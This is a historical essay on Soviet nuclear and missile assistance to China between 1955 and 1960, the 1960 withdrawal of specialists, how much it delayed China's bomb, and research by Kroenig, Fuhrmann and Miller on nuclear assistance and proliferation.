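The Soviet nuclear specialists whom Moscow recalled in 1960 were working under six agreements that the two governments had reached since 1955. Two dealt with uranium prospecting and mining, one with nuclear physics, two with building a nuclear industry, and one, from 1957, with weapons. A former official of the Chinese nuclear ministry told Shen that together they covered a fairly complete system, from finding uranium to testing a bomb. Shen and Xia date the earliest agreement to 1954 in their list but to 20 January 1955 in their narrative. The 1955 date is probably right, since Jersild, writing for the Cold War International History Project, also places all six between 1955 and 1958.

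Before October 1957 Moscow avoided *sensitive assistance*, meaning help that bears directly on making a weapon rather than general scientific or civilian help. Meng Gefei, who ran the physics institute in Beijing, recalled that the documents the Soviets had supplied until then contained no mention of nuclear weapons. Moscow promised nearly everything in the 1957 agreement but delivered unevenly. China received the research equipment, most of a uranium enrichment plant and several kinds of missile, but no bomb.

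### Reactors, machines and uranium

Soviet scientists wanted to equip China before Khrushchev had offered anything. In a letter of April 1954, six months before his trip to Beijing, Kurchatov and the minister for the nuclear industry, Vyacheslav Malyshev, proposed giving China a research reactor, a cyclotron and a smaller accelerator, with the uranium and heavy water to run the reactor. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, cites the letter from a Russian edition of Kurchatov's works. The two men saw the gift as an answer to American help for laboratories in western Europe. They expected it to put China ahead of France in equipment for experimental physics, but noted that the reactor could yield no more than five grams of plutonium a day. Ichikawa thinks Soviet scientists also had a selfish reason, because the Cold War had cut them off from Western research and several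 Chinese physicists had recently studied in the West.

The accord of April 1955 followed this plan closely. It provided for a reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, both at Tuoli, outside Beijing, and China got a reactor of 7,000 kilowatts. Shen and Xia write that the Soviet side handed over the reactor on 27 September 1957, but the newspaper they cite is dated 28 September 1958. Ichikawa confirms the later year from the official Chinese history, which dates the reactor's first sustained operation to 13 June 1958 and the handover ceremony to 27 September 1958. A handover in 1957 would have come before the weapons agreement, but the reactor started up eight months after it, and the ceremony took place while China was shelling Jinmen.

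With the reactor and the help of Soviet specialists, Chinese scientists obtained a small amount of plutonium and trained the engineers who would run larger plants. The accord was for peaceful research, but Nie said at the ceremony that the imperialists could "no longer monopolize atomic weapons".

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was a much larger transfer. In the 1957 agreement Moscow promised to sell the machinery and supply the material to start it up. By the cutoff the plant was basically complete, but builders had done little more than lay foundations for the reactor in the plutonium complex. In their account of the aid, the Russians Evgeny Negin and Yuri Smirnov write that Moscow also sent China a second set of enrichment equipment, taken from Kurchatov's own institute. The official Chinese history does not mention the second set. Ichikawa finds that a photograph in that history resembles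 one of a Soviet enrichment machine, which supports the Russian account of the main plant but not of the second set.

China caused some of the early delays. In July 1957 Nie told Zhou Enlai that China had not yet settled its plan for a nuclear industry, and that the accord of August 1956 needed many changes. The Soviet side was still working to the old terms. In August the Chinese Foreign Ministry asked the Soviet embassy to hold off delivering equipment until the two governments had revised those terms. Two months later they signed the 1957 agreement.

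### Missiles and samples

Moscow delivered missiles sooner than nuclear equipment. In late November 1957 the acting chief Soviet military adviser told the Chinese to expect two trains, 60 railway cars in all, carrying R-2 missiles and their equipment. The trains reached the border station of Manzhouli on 20 December. Jersild, following Lewis and Xue, writes of two R-2 missiles and gives the date as January 1958. Both accounts may describe the same shipment, since most of the cars could have carried launching and handling equipment, and the January date could refer to the start of training on the 11th.

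The R-2 missile, like the two samples promised in March 1957, derived from the V-2. The Soviet army had already retired it. Qian Xuesen told Chinese soldiers that it was not advanced but would serve as a teaching tool and help them avoid wasted effort. The 103 Soviet specialists who came with it trained the first crews, and the Chinese then ran the training themselves. 1,357 Chinese soldiers had qualified by 24 July 1958. In September, China opened a missile school with 12 Soviet specialists among its teachers.

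Anti-aircraft missiles had a quicker military effect. Four sets reached Beijing at the end of November 1958 with 95 Soviet specialists. The air force took two, a test base took one, and Qian's missile academy took one to copy. The Chinese crews passed their live-firing tests by April 1959, and on 7 October a battalion shot down a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft from Taiwan over Beijing. The air force commander said the battle had gone entirely as the Soviet advisers had taught. By Shen and Xia's dates, the missiles arrived more than a month after the 1958 crisis had ended, which contradicts their claim that the missiles enabled China to stop Taiwanese incursions during it.

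Moscow also supplied the Chinese navy with enough anti-ship missiles to equip two companies. The naval agreement of February 1959 added blueprints and devices for 51 types of equipment, including radar and sonar.

China prepared for Soviet help with nuclear weapons that mostly never came. It set up a nuclear weapons institute in Beijing in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet bomb data. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, writes that under the 1957 agreement Moscow also owed China a sample of a second, more powerful type of atomic bomb, which it never sent either. The institute's staff began their own work on the atomic bomb in early 1960, some months after Khrushchev's letter.

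Soviet specialists also kept quiet about the hydrogen bomb. Liu Jie, who had helped negotiate the 1957 agreement, asked the head of a visiting Soviet team how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one. He got no satisfactory answer and concluded that Moscow would not share the technology. Soviet scientists were willing to teach the underlying physics, and in the summer of 1958 Kurchatov had a senior Soviet physicist, Evgeny Vorobyev, lecture at the Chinese Academy of Sciences on nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb. Zhang finds that Chinese designers also had an incomplete Soviet model of the bomb, and that nobody knows how they had obtained it. They started their hydrogen bomb research from this model in 1963, but it proved a dead end.

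### Documents

Soviet ministries sent drawings, manuals and course materials along with the equipment. In Moscow in the autumn of 1957, Soviet defence officials and a Chinese team under Qian argued over the quality of the blueprints, the training of Chinese technicians and who would pay, according to records published by Jersild. Qian had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, so he could compare Soviet technology with American, a subject his hosts were sensitive about.

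Although Beijing talked more and more of self-reliance, it sometimes wanted finished weapons rather than documents. Wang Yi, an officer of the Chinese general staff, told the Soviet side that the "best alternative" would be a finished missile able to carry an atomic bomb. Such a missile would have armed China sooner than drawings, but done less to help it build later ones. Moscow had tested an intercontinental missile that year but did not offer it. In the summer of 1960, departing Soviet specialists took important blueprints home, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

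### Specialists and students

Shen and Xia collect several figures for the number of Soviet specialists in the nuclear programme but do not reconcile them. The lowest comes from a study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, and a colleague.

| Number of specialists | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | Timerbaev; Ichikawa | 111 nuclear specialists and 43 geologists sent in 1958 alone |
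| 233 | Liu, Liu and a colleague | Initial design and construction of nuclear plants, July 1955 to the end of 1959 |
| 640 | Russian sources | The whole nuclear programme |
| More than 1,000 | Yuan Chenglong, a former Chinese vice-minister | The nuclear ministry |

The figures measure different things, and 233 and 640 can both be right if the larger one includes geologists, teachers and weapons lecturers. Yuan's figure is harder to accept. Only 1,285 Soviet specialists of all kinds remained in China at the end of 1958, so he can hardly have meant the number in his ministry at any one time. He may have added up several years of short visits, or remembered the total as higher than it was.

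Vorobyev was the most important of these specialists. He arrived in May 1957 with about a dozen colleagues and stayed until November 1959, training staff at the institute that ran the reactor. Shen and Xia report that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he came and 6,000 when he left. The larger figure probably counts all the staff, not just physicists, since in January 1955 Zhou Enlai had thought China would need 300 to 500 specialists in the whole field.

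Most of the growth from 60 physicists to 6,000 was also China's own work. In April 1956 the Chinese leadership ordered ministries and provinces to send the nuclear programme 1,895 officials and technicians, 5,055 workers and more than 3,000 new graduates. Liu and Liu count about 260 Chinese who trained in nuclear engineering and design under the Soviet programme, in China or the Soviet Union. A few hundred well-trained people can teach thousands more, so the Soviet programme contributed more than the training of those 260.

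Chinese scientists met the fewest restrictions at Dubna, the joint institute outside Moscow, whose rules entitled every member state to its research results. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, worked there from September 1956 to February 1960 and spent his last year as a vice-director. He recalled that Soviet colleagues explained whatever the Chinese did not know. Another physicist, Zhou Guangzhao, valued the unrestrained debate there even more than the direct help. By the mid-1960s he was deputy head of the theory division at China's nuclear weapons academy, and his time at Dubna could help him in that work even without any instruction in bomb design.

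The most sensitive visit lasted just over six weeks. On 18 June 1958 Negin and other specialists from Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons design centre, set out for China to lecture on the atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum implies that they stayed until after Khrushchev decided in May 1959 to stop passing on atomic secrets. Ichikawa says they left on 2 August 1958, while Khrushchev was in Beijing, and this date is more reliable because it comes from Negin, who was there.

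### How Moscow limited its specialists

Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet nuclear ministry, told the specialists who went to China in 1958 that the Chinese wanted to make an atomic bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". But their formal instructions allowed each specialist to lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb for which he had been responsible. Anyone who attended all the lectures could still put much of the picture together. The Soviet leadership refused a proposal to share a more advanced design. The lecturers thought the Chinese had got all they wanted, within the limits of Moscow's rules and the lecturers' own knowledge.

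Other specialists had no clear limits, which could be worse. A 1957 report to the Soviet Central Committee described advisers who had gone to China as teachers without being told what they could disclose. Because they feared punishment for revealing a secret and could not tell which answers were safe, they "sank into passiveness" or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

Vorobyev knew about the Soviet nuclear submarine programme, which Moscow had refused to share when it negotiated the 1957 agreement. According to Meng, Vorobyev wanted to answer his Chinese colleagues' questions but had to guard the programme's secrets, and found this a great strain.

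By the autumn of 1959 the rules had become simpler. Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev was about to leave for China to train missile crews. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, told him to lecture only on equipment the Chinese already had and, when in doubt, to call Moscow on a special line at the Soviet embassy. Savel'ev and Vorobyev later disagreed about whether Savel'ev could lecture on anything beyond tactical missiles. Savel'ev asked Nedelin, who told him not to answer Chinese questions at all.

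In December 1959 the KGB received a report that Chinese scientists had pressed the academician Yuri Rabotnov about classified subjects during his visit to Beijing, but had given him no chance to learn even basic facts about their own laboratories. On Khrushchev's instruction, three party officials then drafted a resolution on secrecy in scientific exchanges, which the party secretariat approved on 16 March 1960. It barred Soviet specialists abroad from showing foreigners any secret material that an agreement did not cover. One of the three officials was Ivan Serbin, head of the Central Committee's defence department, who had sent Vorobyev to China in 1957.

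The resolution did not itself cancel any of Moscow's promises, but officials were already using delay to do so. On 3 July 1960, two weeks before Moscow announced the general withdrawal, Nie reported to Mao that the Soviets had already cut off access to defence technology. Moscow would not send specialists in important fields, or sent them only as "observers". Soviet institutions turned Chinese students away or kept them from anything new. Nie advised Chinese staff in Moscow to ask for what the agreements promised without pressing, and to keep a record of refusals, because repeated requests made China look desperate.

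### Did Khrushchev keep secrets?

Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that he had kept no secrets and that his government had given the Chinese "almost everything they asked for". He had said much the same to visiting Japanese politicians on 3 October 1964, less than two weeks before the first Chinese test. The claim is wrong, since China asked for the teaching model, nuclear submarine technology and help with the hydrogen bomb, and received none of these.

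Nie complained that Moscow meant to stay well ahead and wanted China "to copy their third line or outdated equipment". That description fits the R-2 and the 1951 bomb, but not the anti-aircraft missiles, which brought down a high-altitude aircraft within a year of arriving, or the naval agreement, which included manufacturing rights. By 1960 Nie was also arguing that China should rely on itself, so he had some reason to emphasize what Moscow had refused.

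Liu and Liu find that Moscow transferred advanced technology in some areas, such as the research reactor, but not in others, such as uranium enrichment. *Why Was the Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* uses their work to make a stronger case against the Soviet claims, with the reactor as its main example. The Soviet side supervised construction and got the equipment working, but never supplied the initial designs it had promised. The official Chinese history, however, credits the Soviet side with the initial design and describes Chinese engineers helping to review it. Chinese engineers may have seen the design without getting a full set of drawings to keep.

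Ichikawa argues that Moscow gave more than the official Chinese history admits, and that Soviet planners considered a large transfer desirable. His case is strongest for equipment that the history omits. The Kurchatov letters are weaker evidence because they contain proposals for research equipment and predate Moscow's agreement to help with weapons. Much of his other evidence comes from Negin and Smirnov, who had a Soviet reputation to defend. Even they conceded that "mysteries remained" for the Chinese after the lecturers left.

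The disagreement over enrichment is smaller than it looks. Ichikawa describes the machines that Moscow delivered to Lanzhou, while Liu and Liu ask whether China acquired the technology behind them, including a critical component. Moscow could sell the machines without sharing how to make them. Chinese engineers could then learn to run the plant, but they could not easily repair it or build another without working out for themselves what Moscow had withheld.

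## Did the cutoff stop the Chinese bomb?

The cutoff did not stop the Chinese bomb. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home. The cutoff almost certainly delayed the programme, though nobody has measured by how much. It also reduced Moscow's influence in China, although by 1960 Moscow had little left. The cutoff is best known for supposedly making China's leaders more determined to succeed alone, but this claim has the weakest evidence of the three.

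### What stopped in 1960

The Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 nuclear industrial projects. Shen and Xia report that only nine were complete in September 1960. Engineers had finished or nearly finished the mechanical design for 16, and China had all or nearly all the equipment for 13. Nine projects shut down altogether because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived. Where Chinese engineers had not yet mastered an important technology, they often had to start the project over.

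These figures come from the official Chinese history, one of its editors, and a Chinese Defence Ministry paper of May 1963, when the two governments were quarrelling openly. Chinese officials had some reason to count a project as unfinished. The totals also treat every project equally, although the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which was largely built, mattered far more to the first bomb than most of the others. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) found from American reconnaissance photographs that the plant's main building was largely finished on the outside by September 1959 but had no power supply. It judged that the withdrawal had "greatly retarded" the Chinese programme but could not undo what the Soviets had already done.

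In *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, Zhang dates the Lanzhou plant's startup to 1964. That was about four years later than the two governments had planned in 1958. The cutoff cannot explain the whole delay, because the plant still lacked power ten months before the Soviet engineers left, and their departure coincided with the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward.

The uneven state of the projects also influenced which bomb China built first. In April 1960, before the withdrawal, Chinese planners decided to concentrate on enriched uranium, mainly because the plutonium complex at Jiuquan had made so little progress, according to *Why Was the Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*

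### Project 596

The Chinese leadership began planning to do without Soviet help as soon as it received Khrushchev's letter of June 1959. At a party conference in Lushan that July, Zhou Enlai told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would "use our own hands and start from the very beginning", and would spend eight years developing the bomb. The ministry then set targets of a breakthrough in three years, mastery of the technology in five, and bombs in stock in eight. Zhou also told the ministry to cut some programmes and concentrate on the most urgent problems.

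According to the physicist Hui Zhang, China's leaders named the project 596, after the date of the letter, partly to strengthen the resolve of scientists and technicians. Zhao (2026) reports this explanation in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of recent books on the Chinese arsenal.

Soviet specialists were still working in China at this point, and Beijing did not send them away. In November 1959 Nie Rongzhen recommended that China rely mainly on its own efforts to develop new materials, with foreign aid as a supplement. By July 1960 he was urging Mao to expand scientific intelligence work in capitalist countries, because the Soviet road would become "narrower and narrower". Zhou added that China should buy essential technical material from the West and acquire "through other means" whatever it could not buy.

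After the specialists left, Chinese teams pieced shredded Soviet documents back together, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. The same article describes a parallel Chinese programme, begun during the alliance as insurance against a Soviet withdrawal. This may be true of some parts of the industry, but it is doubtful for bomb design, which Chinese staff began on their own only in early 1960.

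In July 1961 the Central Committee ordered other ministries to transfer people and facilities to the nuclear ministry. The nuclear ministry was to receive 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries, a team of experienced miners, two technical schools, and priority for the output of certain factories. The committee also assigned it a hospital and a sanatorium, and told the railways to treat all its supplies as military freight. In November 1962 the leadership set up a commission of seven vice-premiers and seven ministers under Zhou to speed up the work, as Zhang recounts in his history of the hydrogen bomb.

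China did all this during one of the worst famines in history. Zhao writes that at least 30 million people starved to death during the Great Leap Forward while the weapons programme kept receiving lavish funding. *Why Was the Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* adds that many people in the programme were starving too.

The programme depended heavily on people the Soviets had trained at the reactor outside Beijing, at Dubna or in the missile schools. It also drew on scientists with Western training, such as Peng Huanwu, who had studied under the physicist Max Born and took charge of the hydrogen bomb research in 1963. He is probably the "Peng" whom Kurchatov named in 1954 as one of China's able physicists.

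### From a copied missile to the hydrogen bomb

China launched its first short-range ballistic missile, a copy of the Soviet R-2, on 5 November 1960, less than eleven weeks after the last nuclear specialists had left. The missile went into production in 1962. Soviet instructors had taught the Chinese to use the R-2, so the launch was a Soviet-assisted success even though it came after the cutoff.

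Chinese histories record a failed launch of a medium-range missile in March 1962 and the first successful flight in June 1964. China did not fire a missile with a live nuclear warhead until October 1966. Shen and Xia, following an older study, date the first medium-range test to May 1963 and conclude that China could deliver a bomb more than a year before it had one, which is too early. Intercontinental missiles took much longer, and according to Zhao, the government was still not spending enough in the 1980s to ensure that its only one could reliably reach the United States.

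China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, five years and three months after Zhou announced the eight-year plan. In May 1965 it dropped its second bomb from an aircraft.

The hydrogen bomb is the better measure of what China could do alone. According to Zhang, a small group began theoretical work in December 1960 at the Institute of Atomic Energy, where the Soviets had built the reactor. After the first atomic test, Zhou asked the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu said three to five years, and Zhou thought five was too long. The scientists had so little information that they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and read them for clues. They found one sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller but didn't explain it.

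In February 1965 the ministry set 1968 as the date for a hydrogen bomb test. China beat that target, though accounts differ on the date. Zhang counts the test of 28 December 1966 as the first, while others give 17 June 1967, the date of the larger explosion that completed the series. By Zhang's count, China went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb in two years and two months, faster than any of the other four countries that have done it. Zhang describes this as an achievement without foreign help, which is true of the crucial idea, but the bomb programme still used the industry and some of the people that Soviet aid had provided.

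### How much time did Soviet aid save?

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years. If so, China would not have tested a bomb before about 1979 without that help. This is hard to believe, because China had capable physicists before the Soviets arrived and built a hydrogen bomb largely on its own. The people making the claim also wanted to take credit for the Chinese success or to show how ungrateful Beijing had been.

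Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements, and that no other country would have provided such help. In an earlier book, quoted by the Cold War International History Project, Shen called the achievement "impossible" without Soviet aid. The claim is convincing as a statement about the date, but much less so if it means that China could never have built a bomb, since Mao had the money, the scientists and the will to keep trying.

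Liu and Liu, Chinese specialists in defence technology, argue that the programme's internal strengths kept China on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 even after the Soviets had gone. *Why Was the Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* infers from this that China did not depend on Soviet aid, and adds that the aid became a hindrance. The first inference does not follow, because by the time the Soviets left, China had the machines at Lanzhou, a working reactor and several hundred trained people. China's ability to finish without further help is weak evidence that it could have got that far without any.

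The argument that unreliable aid wasted time is stronger. Engineers had to restart projects that Soviet colleagues had designed. The weapons institute waited well over a year for data that never came. The hydrogen bomb group lost about a year on an incomplete Soviet model, and some of its members returned to that model in 1965. Nie complained that importing complete plants had created a habit of dependence.

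However, these losses are mostly relative to the aid that Moscow had promised. Even an unfinished enrichment plant left China better off than no aid would have. In May 1965 Zhou boasted to military officers that France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, would not have a working uranium-235 plant until 1969. France had chosen to start with plutonium, but if Zhou was right, Soviet machines had put China about five years ahead of a richer country in uranium enrichment.

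The refusal in Khrushchev's letter probably delayed China's first test by months at most, and the withdrawal of engineers and equipment in 1960 must have mattered more. In the letter, the Soviet leadership estimated that China was at least two years from producing fissile material, and it took China almost five. Chinese designers finished a preliminary theoretical design of the bomb in March 1963, but the Lanzhou enrichment plant did not start up until 1964. Even if Moscow had delivered the teaching model on time, China would have had no enriched uranium to put in a bomb until then.

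### What evidence could settle it

A reliable schedule from before the cutoff would show how late China was, but the existing schedules are poor. The 1958 agreement set ambitious completion dates, and when Mao spoke that June of making bombs within ten years, he was encouraging his generals rather than forecasting.

American forecasts are less partisan. After the Sino-Soviet quarrel had begun to threaten the aid, officials reaffirmed in a paper held by the National Security Archive that China would most likely complete its first device in 1963, but warned that the date depended above all on the scale and pace of Soviet help. In another estimate, declassified in February 2026 and published by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, analysts thought early 1964 possible and late 1964 or beyond more likely. By April 1962, in the State Department's *National Intelligence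 Estimate, NIE 13–2–62, April 25*, they expected the first test after 1963, perhaps by several years.

China tested its first bomb one to two years later than the 1963 forecast. But the American analysts did not know which material China was relying on. In 1962 they based their earliest possible date on plutonium. Even in 1964, others were considering whether China could have finished a plutonium reactor after the Soviet technicians left, which an estimate published by the Federation of American Scientists called "a difficult but not impossible task". China's first bomb used uranium. If the Lanzhou schedule is an upper limit, the cutoff delayed the test by between several months and four years. One or two years is a reasonable guess.

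Economists have found a better way to measure the effect of Soviet aid in a civilian industry. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) studied steel plants in the 156 Projects, a set of large industrial schemes that the Soviet Union supported in the 1950s. Construction fell behind schedule, so when the aid stopped in 1960, some plants had received Soviet machinery and training, others only the machinery, and the rest neither. The three groups had looked alike beforehand, so Giorcelli and Li could estimate the effect of each kind of help by following the plants for four decades.

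For about six years, plants that received only Soviet machinery did better than plants that received neither machinery nor training. The advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer significant. Plants that had also received training were about 20 per cent more productive than the machinery-only plants within 20 years, and about 50 per cent more after 40. They also developed new processes and replaced the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. The result held up when Giorcelli and Li allowed for the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

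If the nuclear industry worked in a similar way, Soviet machines would have been enough to bring the 1964 test forward, because it fell within those first six years. The training would have mattered more for what came later. This is speculative, since an enrichment plant is much harder to run than a steel mill. Nobody can repeat the study on the nuclear programme because China had only one enrichment plant, at Lanzhou, and one plutonium complex, at Jiuquan, rather than dozens of similar plants to compare. The most useful evidence would be the nuclear ministry's own records of why each project was late, but few of these are public. Comparisons with countries that built bombs without such help can narrow the range of plausible answers, although those countries differed from China in many other ways.

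### Did Moscow give up its leverage?

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing (not the later Soviet leader), called the decision to withhold the teaching model a "blunder". In his memoir he argued that it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left Moscow with no leverage over China.

He was right that it came too late, but an earlier refusal probably would not have stopped the project either. Mao told the Politburo in April 1956 that China had to have the bomb, as the National Security Archive recounts, and Moscow had given no help with weapons by then. Moscow's best chance to slow China down was probably to refuse to sign the 1957 agreement. That would have left China without the Lanzhou plant and probably delayed the bomb much longer than the cutoff did.

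Brezhnev's point about leverage fits the summer of 1960 better than June 1959. A supplier has leverage while it can credibly threaten to stop something the other side still wants. After the letter, Moscow still had engineers at Lanzhou and equipment still to deliver. It could even have revived the offer of the teaching model. In the spring of 1960, Soviet trade negotiators hinted to the Chinese that Moscow ought to supply the model under the agreement but that someone, meaning Khrushchev, disagreed. Khrushchev gave up this leverage when he withdrew the specialists that summer.

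The aid had not made China much more obedient, either, as the quarrels of 1958 showed. Mao supported Moscow when he chose to, and Moscow rewarded him for it. There is no record of Moscow winning a concession from China by threatening to cut off nuclear aid.

Mao, however, evidently thought of the aid as an obligation. On 18 July 1960, the day the Soviet embassy announced the withdrawal, he told a party conference that if Khrushchev had given China advanced technology "it would have been a difficult debt to repay". He may have been playing down bad news. But Nie and Zhou had already told officials to make few new requests and not to press the old ones, which suggests the leadership wanted to owe Moscow as little as possible.

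After the break, Moscow could only argue against a Chinese bomb. Soviet spokesmen said two or three bombs would make China less safe, because its enemies would aim more weapons at it. Khrushchev said he was not at all concerned about a Chinese test, according to a paper in the National Security Archive. China refused to join the partial test ban that Moscow signed with Washington and London in 1963, and Zhou denounced it as an attempt by the large countries to monopolise nuclear weapons.

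The loss of influence is well documented, because both governments recorded what they asked for and what they were refused. The documents cannot show how much of that loss the cutoff caused, since the two parties were also quarrelling about ideology, India and Taiwan. The nuclear aid also left Beijing with a lasting fear, because Soviet engineers knew where every Chinese nuclear site was. According to the Nuclear Museum, Beijing was worried about an attack and ordered a new secret weapons design centre, partly underground, at Zitong.

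### Did the cutoff strengthen Chinese resolve?

Nie told Mao in July 1960 that the Soviet stranglehold was infuriating but that "indignation is useless". He thought the pressure might push China to develop its own science, and compared the situation to the time when the Nationalist government withheld the Communist army's pay and the soldiers grew their own food. Mao expressed a similar view two weeks later. Shen and Xia conclude that the cutoff may have reinforced Mao's determination.

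China's leaders used the cutoff to motivate people, but it is harder to show that they wanted the bomb more than before. Mao had approved the weapons programme in 1955. Party guidelines of July 1958, a year before the letter, already put nuclear weapons ahead of other national projects. In August 1958 Zhou and the Central Committee approved a plan that put military uses of atomic energy ahead of peaceful ones. The leadership also transferred far fewer staff in 1961 than in 1956, when it moved thousands of people into the nuclear industry, although the 1961 transfers took place during a famine and involved more senior people.

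The documents show a change in China's methods more clearly than a change in its determination to build a bomb. Before 1959 the Chinese expected to learn from complete Soviet plants and a Soviet bomb. Afterwards they did their own research, read foreign publications and bought what they could in the West.

Later commemorations make the question harder to judge. Zhao writes that since the late 1990s the Chinese state has celebrated its weapons scientists as models of patriotism, and that people in China mostly remember the Soviet decision as an undeserved humiliation. The usual story leaves out Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's talk of nuclear war. The party also benefits from saying that foreign pressure made the country stronger.

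The cutoff could also have strengthened China's resolve by changing the argument at home. Many officials opposed the cost of the nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when the economy was collapsing. An insult from Moscow would have given Mao, Zhou and Nie a powerful answer to them, and without it the programme might have faced deeper cuts. Historians would need the minutes of the leadership meetings where these arguments took place to find out, because the party documents that Shen and Xia published record only the decisions.

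## Does the pattern hold in other cases of weapons sharing?

The Soviet Union helped its ally China develop nuclear weapons, held back part of what it had promised, and then stopped helping, but China built a bomb anyway. One case cannot show whether this is typical. Political scientists have compared nuclear assistance across many countries to look for patterns, and historians have described other partnerships in which one state helped another with weapons.

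### Why states give sensitive help

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied the states that supply nuclear assistance, whereas most research on the spread of nuclear weapons has dealt with why states want them. He collected cases of "sensitive" assistance between 1951 and 2000, which he limited to help designing or building a weapon, transfers of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could produce such material. By this definition, the Lanzhou enrichment plant counts, but the research reactor outside Beijing and the R-2 missiles do not.

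Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most in nuclear transfers and that economic motives did not explain them. Kroenig (2010), in a talk of the same name, explained why. He calls a state powerful relative to another if it could put troops on the other's territory. If the weaker state gets a nuclear weapon, the stronger one loses that option and its threats become less believable. It can also be drawn into regional crises, and its promises of protection can become less valuable. A state that could never have invaded does not face these losses, and it may gain if the new weapon hampers a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expected states to help countries they could not invade and countries that shared an enemy with them. He expected less sharing from states that depended on a superpower for their security, since the superpower would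 object.

French help to Israel fits this reasoning well. France had no realistic prospect of invading Israel. Both governments were hostile to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. The Kennedy administration tried to stop the cooperation, but France did not depend on Washington enough to give way. Between about 1958 and 1965, the French built a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona and trained Israeli scientists, and by 1967 Israel had a nuclear weapon.

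China fits less well. The Soviet Union shared an enemy with China, but it also had a long land border with China and an army that could cross it. George Michael, reviewing Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarises how Kroenig deals with this. Moscow saw the United States as its main adversary and accepted the cost of a stronger China, until Khrushchev decided that a nuclear-armed neighbour would harm Soviet interests in Asia. (Michael also credits Moscow with supplying a prototype weapon, which it never did.)

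This account describes what happened but could not have predicted it, because the shared enemy remained a reason to help and the border a reason to refuse through Khrushchev's refusal in 1954, his promise in 1957 and his letter in 1959. How much he needed Mao's political support did change. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, suggests that Moscow supplied the enrichment and plutonium equipment partly because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. But Moscow had promised to help build a complete atomic industry ten months before the shelling of Jinmen began.

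The theory better explains what Moscow stood to lose. By the late 1960s Soviet leaders were considering an attack on China's nuclear forces, and China's weapons had made such an attack much more dangerous.

Michael thinks Kroenig gives too little weight to money as a motive, and he points to North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's help to Iran. His objection matters little for the 1957 agreement, because Moscow's interest in Chinese uranium does not explain it.

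### Does the help work?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 with a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is in each year for countries that have not yet experienced it. The event was a state's first nuclear test or, if it did not test at once, its first assembled weapon. After he allowed for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, sensitive nuclear assistance raised the risk by 711 per cent, about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. When he compared recipients with similar countries that had received no help, it was more than 1,200 per cent. The effect remained when he left out China, Israel or Pakistan in turn.

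These percentages are less precise than they look, because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Most of the twelve recipients Kroenig lists, including Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Algeria, did not have a bomb by 2000. He also records help only as yes or no, so China counts as a recipient from 1958 onwards, just as it would have if Moscow had delivered everything. The results therefore cannot show the effect of a cutoff.

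The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann makes a broader claim. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. In his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), he finds the risk greatest for states that face security threats. His explanation of why suppliers offer civilian help resembles Kroenig's. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he argues that governments use it to strengthen ties with allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies.

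The obvious objection to Fuhrmann's argument is that a government that already wants a bomb will seek out civilian help. Kroenig, who found no evidence that non-sensitive cooperation spreads weapons, was among those who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counts 28 countries that had power reactors, or had started building them, and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had begun a power programme first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. Miller argues that a civilian programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, similarly argues that nuclear supply has often helped to prevent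 proliferation. Part of the disagreement between Miller and Fuhrmann arises because Miller counts only power reactors, while Fuhrmann counts every kind of civilian agreement.

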